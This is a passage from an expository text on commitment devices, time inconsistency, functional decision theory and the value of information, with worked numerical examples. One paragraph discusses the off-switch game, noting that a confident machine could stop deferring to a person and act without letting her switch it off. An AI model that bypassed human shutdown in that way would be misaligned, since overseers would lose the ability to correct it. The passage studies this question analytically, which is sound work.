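Strotz's devices protect an agent from her own later preferences. An agent whose preferences never change doesn't need that protection, but she may still gain from a commitment if someone else responds to it. The benchmark excluded this possibility because it included no other agents.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that this idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of a famous book on game theory rather than the book itself.

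Suppose a seller would accept 100 for a house, a buyer would pay up to 120, and both know this. Any price in between suits them both, so each also knows that the other would give way sooner than lose the sale. Now the buyer signs a contract to pay a third party 30 if she ever pays more than 101. At a price of 102 she would gain 18 on the house and lose 30 on the contract, so she would walk away. A seller who knows about the contract can have 101 or nothing, and takes 101. The buyer gains 19 and never pays the fine. (If the seller has just signed a similar contract against accepting less than 119, they lose the sale.)

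### A firm that moves first

Two firms sell the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each firm does best by producing half of what the other's output leaves of 12:

$$q_1=\frac{12-q_2}{2},\qquad q_2=\frac{12-q_1}{2}.$$

Both equations hold only when each firm produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Suppose instead that firm 1 can irrevocably fix its output first, and that firm 2 sees this choice before producing. Firm 2 will still produce $(12-q_1)/2$, so the price is also $(12-q_1)/2$. Firm 1 therefore earns $q_1(12-q_1)/2$, which is largest at $q_1=6$.

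| Firm 1 commits to | Firm 2 produces | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

Both firms know everything that matters in either version. Firm 1 could have produced 6 without committing, but firm 2 would have produced 4, and firm 1 would have earned only 12. The commitment is worth 2 because it makes firm 2 cut its output. In the benchmark, removing options could only shrink the set of outcomes the agent could reach. Here, removing options also changes what the other firm does, so the inequality no longer applies.

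Once firm 2 has chosen an output of 3, firm 1 would like to cut its own output to 4.5, for a profit of 20.25. If firm 1 were free to do so, firm 2 would expect the cut and would not limit its output to 3. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) traces the leader's advantage to von Stackelberg (1934) and credits Schelling with two conditions for it, that the commitment must be irreversible and that the rival must learn of it reliably.

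### A planner who chooses afresh

Governments often cannot make a policy irreversible. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) show that this can lead to worse outcomes even when the planner knows the effects of every policy and has aims that never change. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth paying for dams and levees. Suppose, using numbers that are not in the paper, that the houses are worth 4 to their owners, floods would do damage of 15, and levees would cost the public 10.

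| | Owners | Public cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No houses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Houses and levees | +4 | −10 | −6 |
| Houses without levees | −11 | 0 | −11 |

Once people have built on the plain, a government that cares about the total builds the levees, because the total is −6 with them and −11 without. People foresee this, so they build, and the total ends up at −6. If the government had bound itself never to build levees, nobody would have moved there and the total would be 0. A law against building on the plain would also work, by restricting the owners instead of the government.

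Kydland and Prescott derive the general result with two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the public's decisions, and $S$ the social objective. The public looks ahead, so $x_1$ depends on $\pi_2$ as well as $\pi_1$. A government that chooses $\pi_2$ when the second period arrives takes $x_1$ as given and sets

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

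The best plan from the start has another term on the left:

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

This term measures how expectations of the later policy affect what people do earlier. In the flood plain, it is the effect of expected levees on house building. By the second period people have already decided whether to build, so the government ignores the term, although it mattered when they were deciding. The best plan is therefore dynamically inconsistent, like that of Strotz's consumer, but here no weights have shifted. Kydland and Prescott stress that the loss is "not due to myopia", since the planner considers the whole future at every step. They also say that uncertainty "is not the central issue".

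Their best-known application is inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, and the central bank wants to minimise unemployment plus one sixteenth of the square of inflation. The bank's best choice is then 4% inflation, whatever people expect. If they expect zero, choosing 4% reduces its loss from 5 to 4. But people understand the bank's reasoning and expect 4%, so unemployment stays at 5% and the loss is 6. A bank that had to keep prices stable would have a loss of 5.

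Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone copy it, but a government that always did so would discourage inventors. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem can arise even when all households have identical tastes, so it does not require a conflict between groups. A binding rule can still be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts "no flood relief, period" with rules that set different responses for different circumstances.

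### When the follower sees imperfectly

Schelling's other condition, that the rival learns of the commitment reliably, may be stricter than it sounds. According to Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller tested this claim with a small version of the two-firm game, which had these payoffs in German marks (the leader's first):

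| | Follower yields | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a large output | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader produces a small output | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's output perfectly, it produces less when that output is large than when it is small. The leader therefore chooses a large output and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's output that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader chose a large output, it will dismiss a signal of "small" as a mistake and yield anyway. But if the follower always yields, the leader does better to produce a small output and earn 6.40, so the follower would be wrong to be sure of a large one. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. If neither player randomises, the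 only equilibrium is for the leader to produce a small output and the follower to hold firm, as if they had moved at the same time. This is true even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium, with 1% noise, the leader chooses a large output 99% of the time. A signal of "small" is then as likely to be true as false, because an actual small output and a misread large one each produce it with probability 0.0099. After that signal, the follower is indifferent between yielding and not yielding, and yields about 49% of the time. It always yields after a signal of "large". The leader earns about 4.78, almost the full value of commitment, and its earnings approach 4.80 as the noise disappears.

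Both equilibria exist in theory, so the experiment helps show which one people reach. Huck and Müller had 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level play five rounds, with a new partner each time. At 1% noise, 13 leaders chose the large output in the first round and 19 in the last. At 10% noise, the number rose from 7, which looks like support for Bagwell, to 14. In a separate ten-round session, 9 of 11 leaders chose the large output in each of the last three rounds. Followers who received the signal "large" held firm in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's action, and the leaders learned to rely on this.

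The experiment is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players in a game with two outputs. It is weaker evidence for the particular equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, since followers rarely saw a "small" signal. Theoretical results also suggest that the advantage of commitment is less fragile than it first appeared. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives small noise, except in games with specially balanced payoffs. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can pay for more precise observation.

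Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier show in *The Limits of Commitment* that a leader who can commit only partly, by ruling out certain sets of actions, may earn less than it would by moving at the same time as the follower.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

Sometimes the other party must respond before the agent acts. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay once they arrive. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the fare at $1,000 and the loss from being left behind at the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

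In the city, paying gains the traveller nothing. She knows in the desert that she will see it this way, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. If the driver's judgement is equally accurate about both kinds of traveller, their expected results are

$$\text{payer: } 0.99(-1{,}000)+0.01(-1{,}000{,}000)=-10{,}990,$$

$$\text{non-payer: } 0.99(-1{,}000{,}000)+0.01(0)=-990{,}000.$$

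Payers do better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. If the driver is never wrong, they do better by 999,000, so the advantage does not depend on uncertainty. The traveller's ranking of outcomes also stays the same on the way. In both places she prefers a free ride to a paid one, and a paid ride to being left behind.

Her trouble comes partly from knowing that she would not pay. A naive traveller who sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay could pass the lie detector and then keep her money.

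Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle doesn't involve even an apparent bargain. A billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will read her intention. If she has earned the money, she will receive it before the time comes to drink, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks. The rules forbid her to arrange a penalty for not drinking or to have someone tamper with her mind.

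A million dollars is easily worth a day's illness. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have won the money or not, whatever she does then, so she will have no reason to drink the toxin, and she knows this tonight. Kavka concluded that she cannot form the intention to drink it just because having that intention would win her the money, since intentions depend on reasons for the act and she has none.

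### Binding, disposition and policy

The traveller could solve her problem with a commitment device. If she signs a contract in the desert with a penalty of more than 1,000 dollars for not paying, she will pay in the city and can honestly say so. *Causal decision theory*, which ranks acts by what they cause, supports this solution, because signing causes her rescue, whereas paying later without a contract would only cost her 1,000 dollars. But she needs a contract, a court and enough warning to use them, and Kavka's rules forbid his agent any such arrangement.

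LessWrong's entry on precommitment distinguishes such *formal* precommitments, including deposits and public announcements, from *effective* ones. In a deterministic world, an agent's future actions are already settled, and an observer who knew her well enough could predict them without a contract. On this view, a formal precommitment only makes her actions easier to predict. That may be enough for the driver, but it leaves open whether the traveller should pay.

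The philosopher David Gauthier defended keeping one's word even when no device forces one to. He thought that people can often tell what others are disposed to do, so those disposed to keep agreements get opportunities that others miss. In his later work he judged whole courses of action, and held that it is rational to carry out a plan if adopting it and following through leaves the agent better off than she would have been without it. By this test, the traveller should pay, because she loses 1,000 dollars but would otherwise have died in the desert. Kavka's agent should drink, because she becomes rich at the price of a brief illness. But someone whose threat has failed to deter should not carry it out if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

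Some defenders of resolute choice appeal to mistakes in the moment, but Gauthier's argument does not depend on them. His difficulty is that he relies on a comparison with a life without the plan, and by the time the traveller reaches the cash machine, she can no longer affect whether she had the plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to change what she compares. Their *functional decision theory* treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one system may compute. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. In the same way, a good predictor's model of the traveller gives the same answer as the traveller herself. Most theories of choice rank an act $a$ by

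$$EU(a)=\sum_j P(a\hookrightarrow o_j;\,x)\,U(o_j),$$

where $x$ is what the agent has observed and $P(a\hookrightarrow o_j;x)$ is the probability of outcome $o_j$ in the hypothetical case where she does $a$. The theories disagree about what to change in that hypothetical case. The causal theorist changes the act and its effects, and so compares −1,000 with 0 in the city. The functional theorist also changes the driver's forecast, and compares −10,990 with −990,000. She pays, even though she can see that she has arrived. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts the difference this way: she asks what would happen if paying were the right choice according to the theory, instead of what would happen if she paid.

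Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument from precommitment is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They call the alternative "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". Under their theory, the agent in the toxin puzzle should drink, provided that the machine's reading depends on what the agent will decide tomorrow.

That proviso matters because a predictor may rely on something other than the agent's reasoning. In MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, for example, the predictor may know only whether the agent is Scottish or English. If a driver judges a traveller by accent, the traveller gains nothing from being disposed to pay. MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a satisfactory account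 of how to reason about a function giving an output it does not in fact give. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a more modest version of functional decision theory, in which the agent exploits a correlation only if she can establish that her policy makes a difference to the forecast, and otherwise follows causal decision theory.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs her 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion simulated the agent's choice and placed the bomb only if the prediction was that she would take the right-hand box. A note explains all this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect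 and nobody to deter.

Functional decision theory tells her to take the left-hand box. Before the prediction, a policy of taking it costs her a $10^{-24}$ chance of death, while a policy of taking the other costs 100 dollars almost for certain. If $D$ is the dollar value she places on her life, the risky policy is better as long as

$$10^{-24}D<100,\quad\text{or}\quad D<10^{26}.$$

But MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain what each act will bring to choose the act with the highest payoff. She can see the bomb, so taking the left-hand box violates this principle.

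Paying the driver violates this principle too, because in the city the traveller knows the outcome of each act, and paying leaves her 1,000 dollars poorer. Anyone who rejects functional decision theory on this principle must also say that paying is irrational, at least for someone who cares only about her own outcome. MacAskill accepts that the act may be irrational even though the disposition behind it is rational to have, and he proposes using causal decision theory to evaluate each separately. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, goes further and says that decision theory concerns which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable. One reader replied that this was an attempt to "define your way to victory".

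| | In the city | With the toxin | Facing the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory, no device | Does not pay | Does not drink | Takes the right-hand box |
| Gauthier's later test | Pays | Drinks | Takes the right-hand box |
| Functional decision theory | Pays | Drinks | Takes the left-hand box |

Gauthier proposed his test before Bomb was devised, so his verdict on the case has to be inferred from the test. By that test, the agent should abandon her plan, as she would a failed threat, because burning to death is worse than anything she would have suffered without it. But a predictor who foresees this will plant the bomb, and she will have to pay 100 dollars to avoid it.

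In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski defends taking the left-hand box. He argues that the problem's description implies things could have gone differently, so we should judge a policy by its expected result over all those possibilities. An updateless agent does this as a general rule. Another commenter points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, a real agent who sees a bomb is in a different situation, and the theory can let the real agent take the right-hand box.

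*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the predictor to an extortionist who can lock up a company's data. The company can pay 100 dollars to recover the data or refuse and bear a large loss. The extortionist also loses something if he attacks a company that refuses, so he attacks only if he predicts payment. A company that always refuses is almost never attacked, but after a rare wrong prediction it must either pay or bear the loss. Critics of functional decision theory focus on the company's situation after the attack, while defenders focus on its policy. The post concludes that this is one of game theory's oldest arguments, over whether to honour a commitment once it is no longer beneficial.

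This describes the disagreement better than treating it as a contest over who gets more utility. Both sides can agree that before the prediction the agent would do well to commit to taking the left-hand box, and that once the bomb is there she would live longer by taking the right-hand one. If the predictor never erred, an agent whose policy was to take the left-hand box would never face a bomb.

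The comparison still favours the defenders in one respect, because a company that refuses to pay has normally adopted that policy and perhaps announced it, whereas the agent in Bomb may never have thought about predictors until she read the note. Functional decision theory therefore requires her to die for a commitment she never made, on the ground that she would have made it.

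## Waiting for information before acting

The fruit grower gained 15 by seeing the December price before she chose, even though she had no rival to influence and no change of preference to guard against. A theorem named after the statistician I. J. Good shows that an agent who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by getting free information before she chooses.

### Good's theorem

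The theorem explains why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose a card drawn from a full pack lies face down on a table. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both figures are correct relative to the evidence behind them, so it isn't obvious why the second is better. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published this example in 1931. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes how A. J. Ayer raised the same puzzle in 1957 and Good answered it ten years later in a three-page note.

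Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $A_j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_1,E_2,\dots$ be the possible results of an observation, exactly one of which will occur. If the agent chooses now, she can expect

$$V_{\text{now}}=\max_j\sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

If she observes first, she can choose a different act for each result:

$$V_{\text{learn}}=\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j\sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u_{ij}.$$

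Good's theorem states that $V_{\text{learn}}\ge V_{\text{now}}$. To prove it, let $A_*$ be the act that is best now. After any result $E_k$, $A_*$ is still available, so the best act at that point is at least as good as $A_*$. Therefore

$$V_{\text{learn}}\ \ge\ \sum_k P(E_k)\sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u_{i*}=\sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{i*}=V_{\text{now}}.$$

The two values are equal only if $A_*$ would still be among the best acts after every possible result. The difference $V_{\text{learn}}-V_{\text{now}}$ is the *value of information*.

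In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income. The government can impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state can't produce a lower total, because it does at least as well in every state. Each state represents a possible result of the observation, and its population represents the probability of that result.

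### What a pause is worth

Suppose an agent can either take an irreversible step that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise, or decline and get 0. If she acts now, her expected gain is 0.6 · 100 − 0.4 · 100 = 20. If she first learns how the step would turn out, she takes it only when it gains, so her expected gain is 0.6 · 100 = 60. The information is worth 40, which is the expected loss it saves her.

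Waiting usually reduces the gain. If it leaves her with only a fraction $d$ of any gain, learning first is worth $60d$, so she should wait if $d$ is more than a third.

| Chance of gain | Best choice now | Learn first, no delay cost | Value of information | Wait if delay keeps more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 30 | nothing |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | nothing |
| 0.6 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 33% |
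| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 89% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

If each year of delay reduces the remaining value by a tenth, she should be willing to wait up to ten years for the answer when the chance of gain is 0.6, but only about thirteen months when it is 0.9. When the chance is 1, waiting has no value, so she should act at once if delay causes any loss.

Information can still be valuable to an agent that is nearly certain, because the size of the possible loss matters too. Suppose the step gains 100 with probability 0.99 and loses 5,000 otherwise. Acting now is worth 49 and learning first is worth 99, so the information is worth 50, more than in the 60–40 gamble.

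Uncertainty is also not enough to make a pause worthwhile, because the information must be able to change what she does. Return to the original gamble and suppose that she can get only a forecast, which is right with probability $q$ whether the step would gain or lose. After a bad forecast, acting still contributes

$$100\,[\,0.6(1-q)-0.4q\,]=100\,(0.6-q)$$

to her expected utility. If $q$ is below 0.6, this is positive and she would act anyway, so the forecast is worthless to her even though it is better than a coin flip. If $q$ is 0.8, she declines after a bad forecast, and the forecast is worth 20. It will sometimes mislead her. With probability 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12, she will decline a step that would have gained 100. Good's theorem concerns what she can expect before she looks, and doesn't promise that she will be glad she looked.

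Frank Ramsey had proved a version of the theorem decades before Good, in a note that remained unpublished when he died in 1930. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, treats the agent's expected advantage as a function $\phi(p)$ of her probability $p$ for some proposition, assuming that she always acts as well as she can given $p$. He shows that the graph of $\phi$ curves upward. An observation will move her probability to $r$ with chance $k$ or to $s$ with chance $1-k$, where $p=kr+(1-k)s$. The straight line between two points on such a curve lies above the curve, so

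$$k\,\phi(r)+(1-k)\,\phi(s)\ \ge\ \phi(p).$$

In the 60–40 gamble, $\phi(p)$ is the larger of 0 and $200p-100$. At $p=0.6$, the graph has a height of 20, and the line from $\phi(0)=0$ to $\phi(1)=100$ has a height of 60. The difference of 40 is the value of information. Hosiasson considered a series of bets and showed that the total expected gain is at least as large for a bettor who knows more about each event. Torsell suggests that Hosiasson probably read another of Ramsey's papers, also unpublished at the time, during a visit to Cambridge in 1929–30, and she acknowledged its influence on her approach.

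### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974, economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, applied this kind of reasoning to development that destroys a natural environment. Suppose an authority can dam a wild valley now or leave it alone for ten years. During those years, a dam would be worth 10 more than the wild valley. After that, it would be worth 100 more with probability 0.6, or 100 less with probability 0.4 if the valley turns out to be precious. The authority will learn which case holds by the end of the ten years.

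| Policy | First ten years | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Leave the valley, but settle now what to do later | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave the valley and decide after learning | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Build now, if demolition were free and complete | 10 | 60 | 70 |

An analyst who simply replaced the uncertain benefit with its average would compare 30 with 20 and recommend the dam. But an authority that leaves the valley alone doesn't have to settle the later question yet, so the right comparison is 30 with 60. The difference between 60 and 20 is the *quasi-option value* of leaving the valley alone. If $X$ is the later benefit of the dam, it equals

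$$E[\max(X,0)]-\max(E[X],0),$$

which Good's theorem guarantees is never negative. The authority in this example doesn't dislike risk. It looks cautious because one of its choices would leave it unable to use what it is about to learn.

The argument therefore depends on irreversibility. If the authority could remove a dam and restore the valley for less than 25, it should build now, since it would collect the extra 10 in every case and need to remove the dam only 40% of the time. A dam that brought more than 40 in the first ten years would also be worth building now, even if nobody could ever remove it. And if the authority could learn the later benefit only by building, it would have no reason to wait, since building would be worth at least 30 and leaving the valley alone would be worth 20.

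The investment rule of Dixit and colleagues can show how much of a firm's wait comes from uncertainty. With steady growth alone, the firm waited until its project, which cost 100, was worth 250. If the project's value fluctuated with an annual volatility of 20% but didn't tend to grow, the firm would wait until it reached about 186. With both growth and volatility, the threshold is about 385. A firm that had to fix its starting date in advance would gain nothing from the volatility, because it couldn't respond to changes in the project's value.

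The *off-switch game* of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) applies the same inequality to a machine that serves a person but is unsure what she wants. The machine can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the act and let her decide whether to switch it off. If the act is worth 100 to her with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise, and she knows which, acting at once is worth 20 and deferring to her is worth 60. The model relies on information never having negative value, as Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*. An obvious objection is that the machine gains nothing by deferring once it is certain the act is good, so the slightest drawback to asking would lead it to act. If the person sometimes errs, the gain disappears before the machine is certain. With these payoffs, the machine does better to defer only while she is more likely to be right than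 the act is to be good. This matters because the machine can be confident when it is wrong, which is when she most needs the off switch.

### When learning first can hurt

Good's theorem covers only free information, so it does not apply when reading a report takes time or effort. It also excludes news that directly changes how much the agent values the outcomes. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel. The theorem also does not apply if other people will change their behaviour because the agent is informed. There are some exceptions even when the information is free and nobody else is involved.

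Ahmed and Salow explain these exceptions with a weaker principle, Conditionality: it never hurts to make one's act depend on the true answer to a question, if one can do so for free. Someone betting on a coin could program a computer to bet on heads if the coin is copper and tails if it is nickel, without ever learning the metal. Having this option can't hurt her, because she could also program the computer to place the same bet either way. Learning the metal and then choosing is as good as having the computer only if, after each answer, she will choose the bet she would have programmed beforehand. If she won't, she may do better not to know. In each of the cases below, the agent could also avoid the harm by binding herself to a suitable response before she looks, so refusing information serves the same purpose as a commitment device.

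Good assumed that the possible results exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is a clock with no markings and one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An agent who glances at it can tell where it points only to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. If the number is even, she likewise becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd.

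Suppose she can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. One returns a dollar if the number is odd, the other if it is even. Before she looks, each bet is worth 50 cents to her, so she buys neither. After looking, she buys whichever bet will lose. She can work this out beforehand, so she should refuse to look.

She could correct the mistake if she knew that her evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", since she would get that evidence only if the hand pointed at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that she knows only roughly what her evidence is, though some philosophers reject this. The case also depends on how a glance affects her beliefs. If she ended up 80% confident of the true position and 10% confident of each neighbour, looking would help her. The counterexample works only if each neighbour gets a probability above a quarter. Ahmed and Salow claim only that nobody could regard Good's theorem as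 obvious if it depends on such details of perception. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the theorem to agents who revise their probabilities without becoming certain of anything, so uncertain evidence doesn't cause the problem by itself.

Good's proof also assumes that the agent is certain she will *conditionalize*, meaning that her new probabilities will equal her old ones conditional on what she learns. Neth argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this, since she might have a stroke or fall for the same fallacies as her friends.

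In one of his examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. She wins 1 dollar if she is right and loses 2 if she is wrong. Someone offers to show her the first toss for free before she decides. The tosses are independent, so if she reasons well she will decline the bet whatever she sees. But with probability $\varepsilon$ she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and take a bet with a true expected value of −1/2 dollar. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth $-\varepsilon/2$ dollars.

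Information can be relevant and still have a negative value. In Neth's other example, the coin has an unknown bias, and seeing heads once should make Ann two-thirds confident of heads on the next toss. A small bet, which wins or loses 1 dollar, would then be worth 1/3. A large bet wins 2 or loses 10, and would be worth −2. If she overreacts and becomes more than 90% confident, the large bet will look better to her. (Neth sets her confidence at exactly 90%, where the two bets tie.) If $\varepsilon$ is now the probability that she overreacts and takes the large bet, looking first is worth

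$$\tfrac13(1-\varepsilon)-2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative if $\varepsilon$ is more than 1/7.

Neth proves that if an agent has any positive probability of failing to conditionalize, and her failures are unrelated to which act is in fact best, then free information is harmful to her in some possible choice. But an agent who only slightly doubts her reasoning may rarely meet such a choice, and Ann should still look at the biased coin if her chance of overreacting is one in ten. Neth thinks the argument explains why some people refuse medical tests that could lead to unnecessary treatment, or avoid checking their investments every day. An investor could get the same protection by checking daily and binding herself to trade only once a year.

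**Risk and the independence axiom.** Good's agent maximises expected utility, and many people don't. Suppose a lottery draws a whole number from 1 to 100, with these prizes in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. It violates the *independence axiom*, under which a prize that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Ahmed and Salow suppose that someone offers to reveal whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it isn't, A becomes identical to C, and B to D. An agent who would prefer A after learning that the number is not above 11 must also prefer C at that point. If she is choosing between C and D, the news may therefore make her switch from D to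 C, so she would pay to choose D before hearing it. If she would instead prefer B and D after the news, it may make her switch from A to B when those are her options.

Defenders of expected utility theory often treat such payments as evidence that the preferences are irrational. But someone who dislikes risk may reply that a little evidence is risky, because it can lead her further from the truth. Neth adds that expected utility theory also recommends refusing free information when agents doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly, so its defenders can't simply treat information avoidance as a flaw in its rivals.

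Bradley and Steele consider an agent with imprecise probabilities, meaning that she has a set of probability functions instead of one. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but she has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a single marble is drawn from. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The overall chance of black is one half however the colours are divided, so the bet is worth 1 to her.

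If she learns which urn the coin toss selected, her probability of black spreads from 0.5 to the full range between 0 and 1, an effect called *dilation*. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3. If she judges options by their lowest expected value, a rule called gamma-maximin, she will decline the bet whichever urn it is and end with 0. She would therefore pay up to 1 beforehand to avoid being told.

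Bradley and Steele compare an agent who declines information to a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and Mr White is sure that all the white ones are. Each would want the information if they could then decide alone. But they know that the committee will follow its more pessimistic member, so they agree to decline it.

They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows her to. This is only a partial defence, because they find it hard to see how paying to avoid free evidence could be worthwhile. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, accept that an agent with a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring information, even when that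 information is relevant to what she wants to predict.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had already found similar cases with sets of probabilities. They also showed that when there are infinitely many possible results, a single probability function can cause problems if it is not *countably additive*. A function is countably additive if the probability that any one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs always equals the sum of their probabilities.

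Suppose a fair coin decides which of two machines prints a whole number. Machine A prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Machine B treats all whole numbers alike, so each has probability 0. The agent can take a bet that wins 1 if machine A printed the number and loses 2 if machine B did. She declines before seeing the number, because the bet's expected value is −1/2. But every number she could see has a positive probability under A and zero probability under B, so seeing any number will make her certain that it came from A, and she will take the bet. Her probabilities for the individual numbers add up to only 1/2, so the equality in Good's proof fails. The problem requires infinitely many possibilities, as with Eve's apple. Neth quotes Kadane and his co-authors as saying that expected utility with a single, countably additive probability function is the only theory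 they know of that never permits paying to avoid free data.

**Ignorance as self-control.** Good's agent also keeps the same preferences after she learns. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000) study people with present bias, who may avoid information because of what they would do with it. Suppose an agent gives half weight to everything that is not immediate. Tomorrow she can enjoy something worth 6 that will harm her the day after. The harm is equally likely to be 8 or 20.

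Today she thinks the pleasure isn't worth the harm in either case. If she stays ignorant, she will abstain tomorrow, because the expected harm of 14 will count as 7 against a pleasure of 6. If she learns that the harm is 8, it will count as only 4, and she will indulge. Today she values that outcome at half of 6 − 8, or −1. It happens half the time, so the free information is worth −1/2 to her.

Ignorance helps her only because, by today's standards, even the milder harm is too great to justify indulging. If the harm were either 2 or 26, with the same average of 14, she would want to indulge in the milder case even by today's standards, and learning would be worth +1. Even in the original case, her ignorance must last until she chooses. Tomorrow she would value the same information at +1, so she will look it up if she still can.

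## How tightly to commit when the future is uncertain

An agent who expects to be present-biased may want to restrict her later choices. If she also expects new information, she has to weigh that restriction against the value of keeping her options open, and decide how tight a restriction to accept.

Return to the task that costs 6 tomorrow and pays 10 the day after, for an agent who gives half weight to everything that is not immediate. When nothing could go wrong, a device that made her do it was worth 2 to her today. Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance of an emergency tomorrow that raises the cost from 6 to 14. In an emergency the task costs more than it pays, so neither today's self nor tomorrow's wants it done. A device that forces her to do it regardless is worth only

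$$\tfrac12\,[\,10-(0.8\cdot 6+0.2\cdot 14)\,]=1.2.$$

A fine of 2, which she pays on the spot if she skips the task, is worth more. On an ordinary day, working is worth −1 to her and skipping −2, so she works. In an emergency, working is worth −9, so she skips the task and pays. Today the fine is worth

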